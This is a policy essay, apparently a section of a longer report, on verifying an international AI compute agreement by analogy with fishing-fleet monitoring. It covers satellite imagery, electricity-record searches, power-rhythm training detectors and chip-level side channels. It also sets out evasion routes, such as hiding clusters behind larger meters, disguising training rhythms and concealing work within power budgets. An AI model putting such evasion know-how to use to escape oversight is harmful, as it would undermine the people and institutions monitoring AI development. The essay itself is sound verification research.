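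All this assumes that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can completely rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

The largest data centers may be easier to find than the number of buildings suggests. Scher and colleagues note that heavy power lines are visible even in public satellite images, and that few other kinds of facility, such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants, need comparable amounts of electricity. Inspectors could visit every smelter to check that it had not been turned into a data center. But they could not visit every building that uses as much electricity as a hotel, so the approach fails at sizes well above the smallest clusters that the MIRI draft would regulate.

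### Heat and turning fans

An ordinary photograph shows a chiller, but not necessarily whether it is running. Wasil and colleagues favor thermal cameras, which might help because a data center turns almost all its electricity into heat. Baker and colleagues would combine infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

There is little evidence that thermal images from orbit can show how much power a data center uses. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. It says the heat patterns show which chillers and transformers are active, but the announcement gives no power readings to compare with the picture. According to Payload, a space-industry news outlet, the satellite's camera had failed before SatVu released the picture. SatVu launched another satellite in March 2026. FAS thinks SatVu's images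 could be useful for data centers but lists the subject as future research. No one appears to have published a comparison of satellite heat measurements with the known power use of a group of AI data centers.

Such a study would have to estimate how much heat leaves the site, but a thermal camera measures only how hot surfaces are. Cooling towers carry much of the heat away in evaporating water, so their surfaces may stay fairly cool. Sunlight also warms roofs, so images taken at night would be easier to interpret.

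The Rockdale picture also shows a more basic limit, which is that a bitcoin mine gives off heat just as an AI data center does. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is about two-thirds of the IT power in Epoch AI's whole catalog.

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started up, but ordinary satellite photographs can also provide clues. Many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats smears on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. It estimates the site's IT power at 133 megawatts. At another site, smears appeared on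 only a few fans and builders were still at work, so Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* puts the IT power there at zero.

### What stays hidden inside

In late 2024 the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from images how many chips a data center has, what type they are and how much power they use. FAS accepts that no satellite camera can see chips indoors, but replies that images are still useful for checking visible equipment and construction and for making broad estimates of capacity.

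Epoch AI's results suggest that counting coolers usually gives a usable estimate of how much power a site could draw, though not of how much it draws on a given day. Average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Pilz and Heim's objection still mostly applies to the number and type of chips. An analyst can calculate the number from the power only if the type is known, and Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner bought shortly before the site opened. That inference is sensible for a company with public accounts, but it would be much weaker for a secret site with smuggled chips.

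Assuming the wrong type of chip can change an estimate of a site's computing capacity considerably. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has slightly less power but about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more work per watt. Operators can also put new chips into old buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that between 2026 and 2028 the site's power will rise by two-thirds while its computing capacity grows more than fourfold. An inspector could see the new coolers from above, but not most of the increase in computing capacity.

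Analysts can see inside a data center only before the roof goes on. FAS suggests that the foundations of a new hall can show where the rows of racks will stand, which might help analysts estimate how many chips it will hold. An agency would need to be watching the site at that stage of construction, so this method too works best for sites that someone has already found.

Images also don't show who is using the chips. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses them but marks the guess as speculative.

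For a treaty that limits training, the most important unknown is what the chips are doing. Data centers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, and the cooling fans run in both cases. Fishing is easier to recognize from outside because a trawler slows down to tow its net, and Argentina can fine a foreign vessel using its speed as evidence. A data center with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents, at the ratio Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a data center of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, and photographs from the week before and the week after would probably look the same.

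Outside views could be more useful for checking that a data center is switched off. The MIRI draft would require owners to power down chips whose use inspectors can't verify. If the fans at a large site were stopped and the chillers were cold, that would be fairly good evidence that nobody was training a model there. But a satellite image shows only one moment, and the chips could be running an hour later. A meter on the power line would cover the time between images, but the owner or the electricity company would have to agree to share the readings.

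## Small computing sites found through electricity records

Developers can split a training run among many small sites, though this makes training less efficient. Such sites are like boats too small for radar to detect reliably, because an analyst looking at a satellite image would have no reason to notice a room with 16 chips in it. But the chips still need electricity, and utilities record nearly all the electricity they sell. Parshall used American data to work out how small a site those records could reveal, starting at 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold above which the MIRI draft would require registration.

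### How a small site looks on a meter

An H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent, so a 16-chip site needs about 26 kilowatts. The average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so a site in a private house would use as much power as about 20 homes. It would probably also need a second air conditioner, running even in winter. Parshall thinks nobody could run such a site unnoticed on a household meter.

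Among businesses, 26 kilowatts is ordinary. By Parshall's estimate, about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. But most of them use far less power at night, whereas a training site runs around the clock. Engineers describe this difference with the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

An office that averages 30 kilowatts and peaks at 60 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical for a business. A training site's load factor would be close to 1. Parshall found that only six of 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, or 0.8 percent, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. An operator could imitate office hours by switching the chips off for half the day, but they would then do only half as much work.

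If the same 0.8 percent share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have a little over 7,000 to visit. That is manageable, and far fewer than a satellite search might wrongly flag. The share is a rough estimate, though, because it is based on six buildings in a sample of mostly university and public buildings, and the sample provides no information about buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts.

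### Energy balance and stolen power

A load factor is useful only if the power passes through the customer's meter. Someone who taps the line ahead of the meter can have a perfectly normal bill. Utilities look for this kind of theft with an energy balance, which relies on the fact that the power entering a line must equal the sum of its customers' meters plus the losses in wires and transformers:

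unmetered power = power entering the line − sum of customers' meters − expected losses

Suppose 1,000 kilowatts enter a line, the meters add up to 930, and engineers expect losses of 40. That leaves 30 kilowatts unaccounted for. If the loss estimate could be wrong by 10 kilowatts either way, a 26-kilowatt theft would still be noticeable. On a line ten times as large, if the possible error also grew tenfold to 100 kilowatts, the same theft would not be noticeable.

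Engineers can avoid some of this error by looking for sudden changes instead of a steady gap. Parshall tried this with data from the California Institute of Technology's campus network. When a 26-kilowatt load switched on, the jump was five to seven times the usual background variation, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times the largest ordinary jump of the day. A site that was already running when monitoring began would show up only when it stopped or restarted.

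### British Columbia's cannabis growers

The best precedent comes from British Columbia, where indoor cannabis growers stole power from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. *Letter from Greg Reimer*, a 2016 open letter by a BC Hydro executive, gives the utility's estimates that growers were stealing 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and later 850. Reimer wrote that the increase followed a law that let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. Presumably growers began to bypass their meters to stay off the lists, much as a crew might switch off a transponder that officials had started to watch.

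The lists also included many innocent people. A home qualified if it used more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 3.9 kilowatts on average. In one May, 3,986 homes in the city of Nanaimo exceeded that threshold, according to Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops*. Police found only 2,113 indoor growing operations in the whole province in 2010.

BC Hydro then replaced nearly all its customers' meters with smart meters, which record hourly use. It also set up 9,116 measuring points on its lines, mostly on equipment it already had. Each feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to a district, had about six of these points and about 1,300 customers. BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program* says that theft fell by more than 80 percent.

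Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were stealing power at the peak. He divided the stolen energy by the 20 to 32 kilowatts that a typical grower's lamps used, which is close to the load of a 16-chip site. Counting fans and cooling as well would have given 1,200 to 1,700 larger sites. Other estimates vary just as much. *Numbers On Electricity Theft By Pot Growers*, a newspaper column archived by the Media Awareness Project, cites one report of about 2,000 sites in 2003 and another, from 2011, of 6,336.

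The 80 percent figure is also uncertain because it is a share of BC Hydro's own estimate of theft. An opposition politician accused the utility of inflating that estimate to justify the cost of the meters, which Reimer denied. Evidence from the police gives the figure some support. A sergeant told The Tyee (2018) that the meters had "definitely made it more difficult to steal power", and police requests for customers' bills had fallen by 90 percent since 2014.

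The new customer meters probably account for more of the drop in theft than the energy balance does, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro only began to add readings from its lines in late 2014. Still, before the new meters, the utility caught between 430 and 594 thieves a year, perhaps a tenth of the total. Afterward, it removed most of a large number of hidden loads, each about the size of a small computing site.

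### What other utilities found

Cryptocurrency miners are a closer match for AI, since they also run rooms full of processors day and night. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The average raid took about 25 machines. At 3.5 kilowatts each, in line with figures from Russia and Iran that Parshall collected, those machines would have drawn nearly 90 kilowatts.

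The Spanish utility Endesa found 29 cannabis farms that were stealing as much power as 10,000 households need (Triguero, 2026, *Spanish energy operator Endesa catches 29 cannabis farms in Malaga province*). Toronto Hydro installed meters upstream of its customers to find where power was disappearing, according to Utility Dive.

Even experienced utilities find no theft in many of their inspections. Endesa said in 2021 that half of its inspections found theft when AI chose the targets, but in 2024 it found 71,000 cases in about 428,000 inspections, or 17 percent. Data analysis doesn't necessarily produce most of the leads, either. When five British suppliers counted their leads in 2013, 8 percent came from data analysis and 26 percent from meter readers.

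China's experience is the least encouraging. In 2021 the government banned cryptocurrency mining and ordered officials to look for miners in electricity records and internet traffic. Researchers at Cambridge, using data from mining pools, put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at almost nothing in August and at 22.3 percent in September. They concluded that a good deal of mining had gone underground. The government had apparently missed many miners, even though it controlled the grid and was intent on finding them.

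In almost all of these cases, the utility was losing money to theft or to businesses paying household rates. A computing site that paid its bills would be a good customer, and Parshall points out that nobody would look for it unless a regulator asked.

### Sites behind someone else's meter

An operator could also place a site inside a factory or large office building that already uses a lot of power. The host's meter would record the extra load, so no electricity would be unaccounted for, and a large host's total use might barely rise.

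| How the site gets its power | On the customer's meter | In the energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| Own meter, bills paid | Unusually steady load | Nothing missing |
| Line tapped ahead of the meter | Nothing unusual | Missing power |
| Through a larger user's meter | A small part of a larger load | Nothing missing |
| Own generator | No record | No record |

Parshall relies on inspections to find sites that draw power through a larger user's meter. He assumes that a site would escape notice if it used less than a fifth of that user's power. On that assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States use enough power to hide a 16-chip site. Inspectors would not have to visit them all, because a large training run needs many such sites and finding one would expose the scheme.

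If inspectors visit a randomly chosen fraction f of the candidates, each hidden site has a chance of 1 − f of escaping. With k hidden sites,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors must visit about 3 percent of the candidates if there are 100 hidden sites, 26 percent if there are 10, and 95 percent if there is only one. Parshall's estimates assume that the run takes two years, that inspectors know how large the sites are, and that they always detect a hidden site when they visit it.

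| Size of the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so inspections on this scale are feasible. For the run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have an even chance of finding the first site within six months. The evader would not improve its odds by using 262 sites to finish in one year, because twice as many sites would each be exposed for half as long.

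Using fewer, larger sites would not make hiding much easier either. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand places in the country could hide it, so 329 visits a year would be enough. Many small sites would also involve many people. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician about once a year, and electricians and building staff might wonder what the machines were for.

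The method is much less effective at finding the smaller runs that the MIRI draft would ban. A cluster of 16 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in two years, and inspectors would need more than 110,000 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding it among 235,000 candidates.

Some inspections would also fail even at the right building, and if half did, inspectors would need twice as many visits. Parshall also tested his assumption that a site using more than a fifth of its host's power would be noticed. A simple check for a lasting rise in monthly energy use missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites, which would roughly double the number of places to inspect. Together, the two problems would raise the total about fourfold, to around 10,000 visits a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP and nearly 100,000 for one of 10^25.

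A 95 percent chance of discovery might not deter everyone. By Parshall's reasoning, evasion is worthwhile if the gain from success is more than 19 times the penalty for being caught. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a model might think the gain was that large.

### The rhythm of a training run

Power use can also help inspectors tell whether the AI chips in a room they have found, or in a declared data center they monitor, are training a model. During training, the chips calculate together, slow down while they exchange results, and then start again, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. When chips are answering customers' questions, their power use doesn't rise and fall together, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

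*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program designed to find this rhythm in readings from a meter on the building's supply. The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so the program uses a method from sonar for following a changing tone. With five minutes of simulated readings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It needs at least two readings a second, but most American business meters record only a total every 15 minutes or every hour, which would erase the rhythm.

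The researchers then tested eight ways of disguising a run. Seven hid at most 24 percent of the five-minute periods. The eighth made the work highly irregular and hid up to 73 percent. In a small experiment, however, it required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. After a full day, the program had still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised in this way. The rest were hard to detect in nearly every period, just as some boats may be hard for radar to detect on every pass.

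All of these power readings came from a simulation. The program also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so Kimpson and colleagues warn that other repetitive computing jobs could trigger it. Equipment that smooths a data center's power use to protect the grid could hide the rhythm, in which case inspectors would need a meter closer to the chips.

Parshall instead added the recorded power use of training jobs on small groups of chips to measurements from two campus grids. The jobs' power rhythm was often clear at the supply to a single building, but it could disappear farther up the grid, depending on how the site was wired. False alarms would make a national search impractical for now. One false alarm a day on each of the country's 200,000 feeders would be about 6 million a month. The rhythm is therefore more useful for checking a building that inspectors already suspect.

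### Meters on individual chips

Sensors attached to a chip's power cable give much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their detection program could tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

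Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also tested one H200, but used a program that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had mixed into ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. The program may also learn to treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the declared work.

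Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses for each operation varies with its settings and the data, so an operator can do extra work without raising total energy use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the chips' declared capacity. With strict extra checks, such as repeating the declared work under the same conditions, inspectors could limit hidden work to 5.9 percent. If that figure held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the work of 590 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

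Ansari warns that training and everyday use of models are becoming more alike, which could make them harder to tell apart by their power use.

### Who controls the electricity records

Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. A 26-kilowatt site uses about 228,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A diesel generator producing roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per liter would burn about 65,000 liters to supply that. Neighbors might notice the noise and the fuel deliveries, but the utility would have no record of the site.

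Privacy law may keep inspectors from using existing electricity records. For more than a decade, Sacramento's municipal utility searched its customers' data for signs of cannabis growing. It sent police over 33,000 tips, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), and the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. According to EFF, a digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs, a court has ended the program because state law protects residents' usage data, with narrow exceptions. Searches of business meters might survive a similar challenge, since American law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes.

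The estimates could also be quite different in another country. About 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters, and the number of possible hosts and the usual load factor depend on a country's industries and climate. A small country would have fewer places to search, while a country with many factories that run day and night would have more buildings whose electricity use resembles that of a training site.

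Parshall limits his conclusion to domestic searches in which inspectors can trust the meters. Under a treaty, the suspected government might own the utility and could alter or withhold the readings. Random inspections would not solve this, because inspectors would need electricity records to draw up the list of candidate buildings. If the government kept a tenth of the candidates off the list, including all its hidden sites, inspectors could visit every building on the list and find nothing.

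## Where the comparison between fleets and data centers holds and where it fails

A coastal state usually wants to find illegal boats in its own waters, but inspectors under a compute agreement might have to search the territory of a government that is hiding a site from them. The table lists this and other differences between fleets and data centers, a few of which make compute verification easier.

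| Property | Fishing fleets | Computing sites | Effect on the verifier of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | A boat may stay for a day | A building stays for years | Helps |
| Number of targets | About 4.7 million vessels | Roughly 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, but millions of buildings that could hold a small site | Helps with large sites, hurts with small ones |
| Equipment | Many shipyards can build a trawler | A few factories make advanced chips | Helps |
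| What an image shows | Trawling changes a boat's speed and course | Training does not change a roof | Hurts |
| Cost of a miss | Some fish | A model that people can copy | Hurts |
| Opponent | Mostly private owners and crews | Possibly a state | Hurts |
| Place | Open water and foreign ports | Territory whose government can refuse entry | Hurts |
| Change over time | A trawler stays much the same | The same ability needs less compute every year | Hurts |

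### Time to look and places to look

A fishing boat can leave an area before the next satellite pass, but most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build. Getting power can take even longer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that securing electricity and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. An observer may therefore have a long time to notice a large new site before its first chip runs.

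That advantage disappears if the chips go into an existing building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and think a state could probably hide a cluster that size. Hundreds of data centers already have enough power for such a cluster. Governments also have their own power sources, such as the reactors on naval ships. Twenty of these clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and a state might accept the extra cost of training across all of them.

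There are far fewer large data centers than fishing vessels. The world has about 4.7 million fishing vessels, according to Lanka Business Online's *Asia drives global aquatic production to record high, powered by aquaculture expansion*. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026, so there must be more by now. Even if the number had quadrupled, inspectors could visit every site once a year by making about 40 visits a week. They could not do that for smaller sites, which could be in any of several million ordinary buildings.

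AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay against a proposed American moratorium on building data centers. The rest included video streaming, shopping and banking. Some data centers also run classified government networks, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings.

Images are less useful for monitoring data centers than fishing boats, because a trawler towing a net moves in a recognizable way, while training leaves no visible sign on a building. This may not matter much for unregistered sites, because an unregistered cluster above the agreed size would be a breach whatever it was running, whereas an untracked boat is often legal. At registered sites, inspectors would need data from inside to detect training. Ansari reports that programs with access to cloud companies' power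 and network data have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool them.

### What a missed violation costs

Fish stocks can survive some illegal fishing because the remaining fish breed, so an authority that prevented 80 percent of it would have solved most of its problem. But a compute agreement might not survive a single failure. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that once someone has trained a dangerous model, other countries may never be sure it is gone. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody can reliably prove that every copy has been deleted, so even a government that did delete them all could not convince its rivals.

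Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A cluster small enough to avoid registration under the MIRI draft could therefore run a model trained in a huge secret data center.

Some undetected training runs would do little harm. The draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. A secret run just above the limit might produce a model no more capable than those already available. The most dangerous runs to miss would be very large ones, which are also the easiest to find, at least until better methods let small clusters do the same work.

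The more groups try to break an agreement, the higher the detection rate it needs. Suppose five groups each attempt a dangerous run over the life of the agreement. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, roughly radar's detection rate for a mid-sized ship, they have only a 33 percent chance of stopping all five. If they have a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of stopping all five rises to 77 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, they would need about a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. A lower rate might be enough if it discouraged most groups from trying.

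Inspectors would also have to find the site before the run ended:

time available to find a site = construction time + length of the run − time needed to confirm and act

The table uses an invented figure of six months for confirming a suspicion and stopping the run. The last column gives the monthly chance of discovery inspectors would need for a 95 percent chance of finding the site in time.

| Site | Construction | Run | Time available | Monthly chance needed |
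|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data center | 18 months | 3 months | 15 months | 18% |
| Existing building, same number of chips | None | 3 months | None | Too late |
| Existing building, a third as many chips | None | 9 months | 3 months | 63% |
| Existing building, an eighth as many chips | None | 24 months | 18 months | 15% |

These percentages are calculated as if each month's search were independent of the others. A building that is missed in one satellite image tends to be missed in later ones, so a search that relied on satellite images would need to perform better than the table suggests.

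If inspectors could enter a suspicious building within two weeks, they would save five and a half months in every case, which could matter more than a better satellite. At sea, the necessary speed depends on the purpose. A patrol needs a detection within hours, but a ministry setting next year's quota can use a count that is months old, and a port official may find illegal catch weeks after a fishing crew took it.

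Secret training runs might last longer than commercial ones. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* says that developers have economic reasons not to train a model for more than about nine months, and that leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. Presumably a model trained for longer would be out of date by the time it was finished. But if an agreement had stopped everyone else, a secret project would have less reason to hurry, and inspectors would have more time to find it.

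### When the host government is hiding the site

Private owners do most illegal fishing, and many governments want to stop them. If a company hid a data center from its own government, the search would be similar, because the government could use its police and electricity records to find the site. But if the government was hiding the site, it could use the same police and records to mislead inspectors.

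The fleet off North Korea is the closest fishing parallel to a data center, because the coastal state was apparently selling permits to the boats that outsiders were trying to count. Inspectors could still wait for those boats in their home ports, outside North Korea, but they can't do the same with a data center because it never leaves its host's territory.

A government may also refuse entry for reasons unrelated to cheating. Barnett points out that some AI chips may be in military data centers, whose owners would not want foreign inspectors inside, and that rivals would remain suspicious even if nothing illegal were happening there. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities.

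Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to carry out intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI, but might if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Satellite images, power records and supply-chain documents could partly replace inspections at sensitive sites.

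A ban in one country can also move the industry somewhere else. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but construction continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Asterisk. Some of the squid fleet may likewise have moved to other fishing grounds when it left North Korean waters in 2020.

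### Falling compute requirements

A limit on training compute may allow more capable models in five years than it does today, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The effect of a rule for trawlers longer than 15 meters will stay nearly the same over that period.

Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates and gets about threefold. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds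 that this minimum halved about every two months.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 12,000 H100s for 100 days. The table shows how long it would be before an equally capable model could be trained in 100 days on 1,000 of these chips, or on the 16 that an owner could keep unregistered under the MIRI draft.

| Yearly improvement | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
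|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.6 years |

Governments would have years to adjust the limits under the slowest estimate, but under the fastest, unregistered clusters could match today's large training runs before inspectors had finished their first count of the chips.

Progress might be slower under an agreement than these estimates suggest. Epoch AI thinks much of the past improvement came from better training data, including data that larger models generated. One small model kept 97 percent of a larger one's abilities after training with 3 percent of the compute. Evaders could learn from larger models in this way to catch up with those that already exist, but not to go beyond them. Some improvements also save a larger share of compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments,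 replacing an older model design with a newer one cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds for modern models, a cap on large runs would also slow the progress that undermines the cap. But the evidence is weak because these experiments used far less compute than real training runs.

An evader may also lack the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given ability varies by a factor of up to 61 between developers. A group with poor methods might need thousands of chips where a leading company would need a hundred. But developers use a lot of compute on experiments before the final run, and Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* points out that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result with much less. A leak of methods could therefore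 weaken the cap even if no chips were moved.

A fixed threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has the opposite problem. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more models cross the threshold each year. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising it may be sensible for a law that imposes reporting duties, but a treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to lower its threshold over time.

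The alternative is to slow the research, as the MIRI draft proposes. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the relatively few people able to advance the field, but this would help much less if AI systems took over the research.

### Does continued overfishing show that monitoring failed?

Satellites have tracked fishing fleets for years, yet overfishing continues. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that FAO's 2026 assessment classifies 37.6 percent of fish stocks as overfished. The sustainably fished share fell from 64.5 to 62.4 percent in two years, according to the seafood certification body MSC (2026). The fishing record could be read mainly as a warning about what monitoring can't do.

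However, these numbers are a poor test of monitoring, because a fully tracked and licensed fleet can still overfish if its government sets the limits too high. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that illegal fishing is a problem but that insufficient management is a bigger one. According to MSC, stocks tend to be healthy where governments manage fisheries effectively. FAO estimates that 72.6 percent of the catch it assessed came from sustainably fished stocks. This is higher than the percentage of stocks that are sustainably fished, because governments manage large and valuable stocks better. The recent decline may also be partly due to a change in how FAO counts stocks, since it now assesses 2,665 separately instead of about 500.

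The objection is stronger when it concerns enforcement. Being seen did not stop the Chinese boats near the Northern Limit Line, so better detection would not have stopped them either. It also would not stop violations of a compute agreement if the members were unwilling to punish them.

### Is computing too general to control?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to governing AI through its ingredients. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that AI is a label for many uses of computing and that no clear line separates it from the chips, networks, data and software that people use for everything else. He writes in *It's just distributed computing* that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". He would rather regulate particular applications.

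Large training runs currently depend on equipment that is much easier to separate from ordinary computing than Mueller suggests. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced is an AI chip of the relevant kind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?*. An agreement that covered only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would affect almost no computer users.

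Mueller's objection becomes more persuasive as the limit falls. Falling compute requirements could therefore make him right later, even if he is wrong now. Inspectors looking for 16-chip sites would need the electricity records of many innocent businesses, and Sacramento's search for cannabis growers shows how badly that can go. If people could train a dangerous model on pooled gaming chips, as Scher and Thiergart fear may eventually happen, enforcement would extend to private homes.

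His alternative has a different weakness, which is that rules about applications take effect after a model exists, when people may already have copied it. That is acceptable if most of the harm comes from particular uses, but not if a model is dangerous in anyone's hands. People disagree about which is true, and evidence about detection can't settle it.

*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group that also opposes a pause, makes a more political argument. It responds to a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic, a leading AI company, said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The group argues that governments would not want to expose their technology to foreign inspectors, and that even reliable detection would not let them force a large, powerful state to comply. When the group promoted an international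 body to identify cyberattackers, it found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit. The START treaties show that rivals can accept inspections, but those treaties depended on both sides wanting to keep them. Nothing in the fishing record suggests that evidence alone can compel a great power, since China responded to the evidence about its squid fleet without identifying any boats.

### What fishing adds to the nuclear record

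Nuclear inspection looks like a better model because it already deals with secretive states, restricted sites and high stakes, and has a fairly good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

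One of the failures of earlier verification systems matters a great deal for undeclared data centers. The first inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed the ones they had not. Iraq came close to developing a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then made it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious undeclared sites. Baker suggests that AI verification could develop in the same way, starting with a limited system that governments could quickly expand.

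That may overestimate the time available. The nuclear programs that inspectors missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, so governments had time to improve the rules. If inspectors miss a 100-day training run in a converted building, they may not learn of it until the model is finished.

Nuclear programs are also easier to detect in some ways. They need rare materials, while a data center, according to Asterisk, needs little that is rare except its chips. About 300 stations around the world monitor for nuclear explosions and sample the air for traces of them, but a training run emits nothing that a distant station could detect. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, therefore recommends nuclear arms control as a model for setting limits and handling crises, but not for enforcing those limits.

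The nuclear record can't provide a reliable detection rate because so few states have tried to cheat. Even if inspectors had caught three violators out of three, the true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Nobody can count the attempts that remain secret, either. Radar's detection rates at sea, by contrast, come from tests with large numbers of ships.

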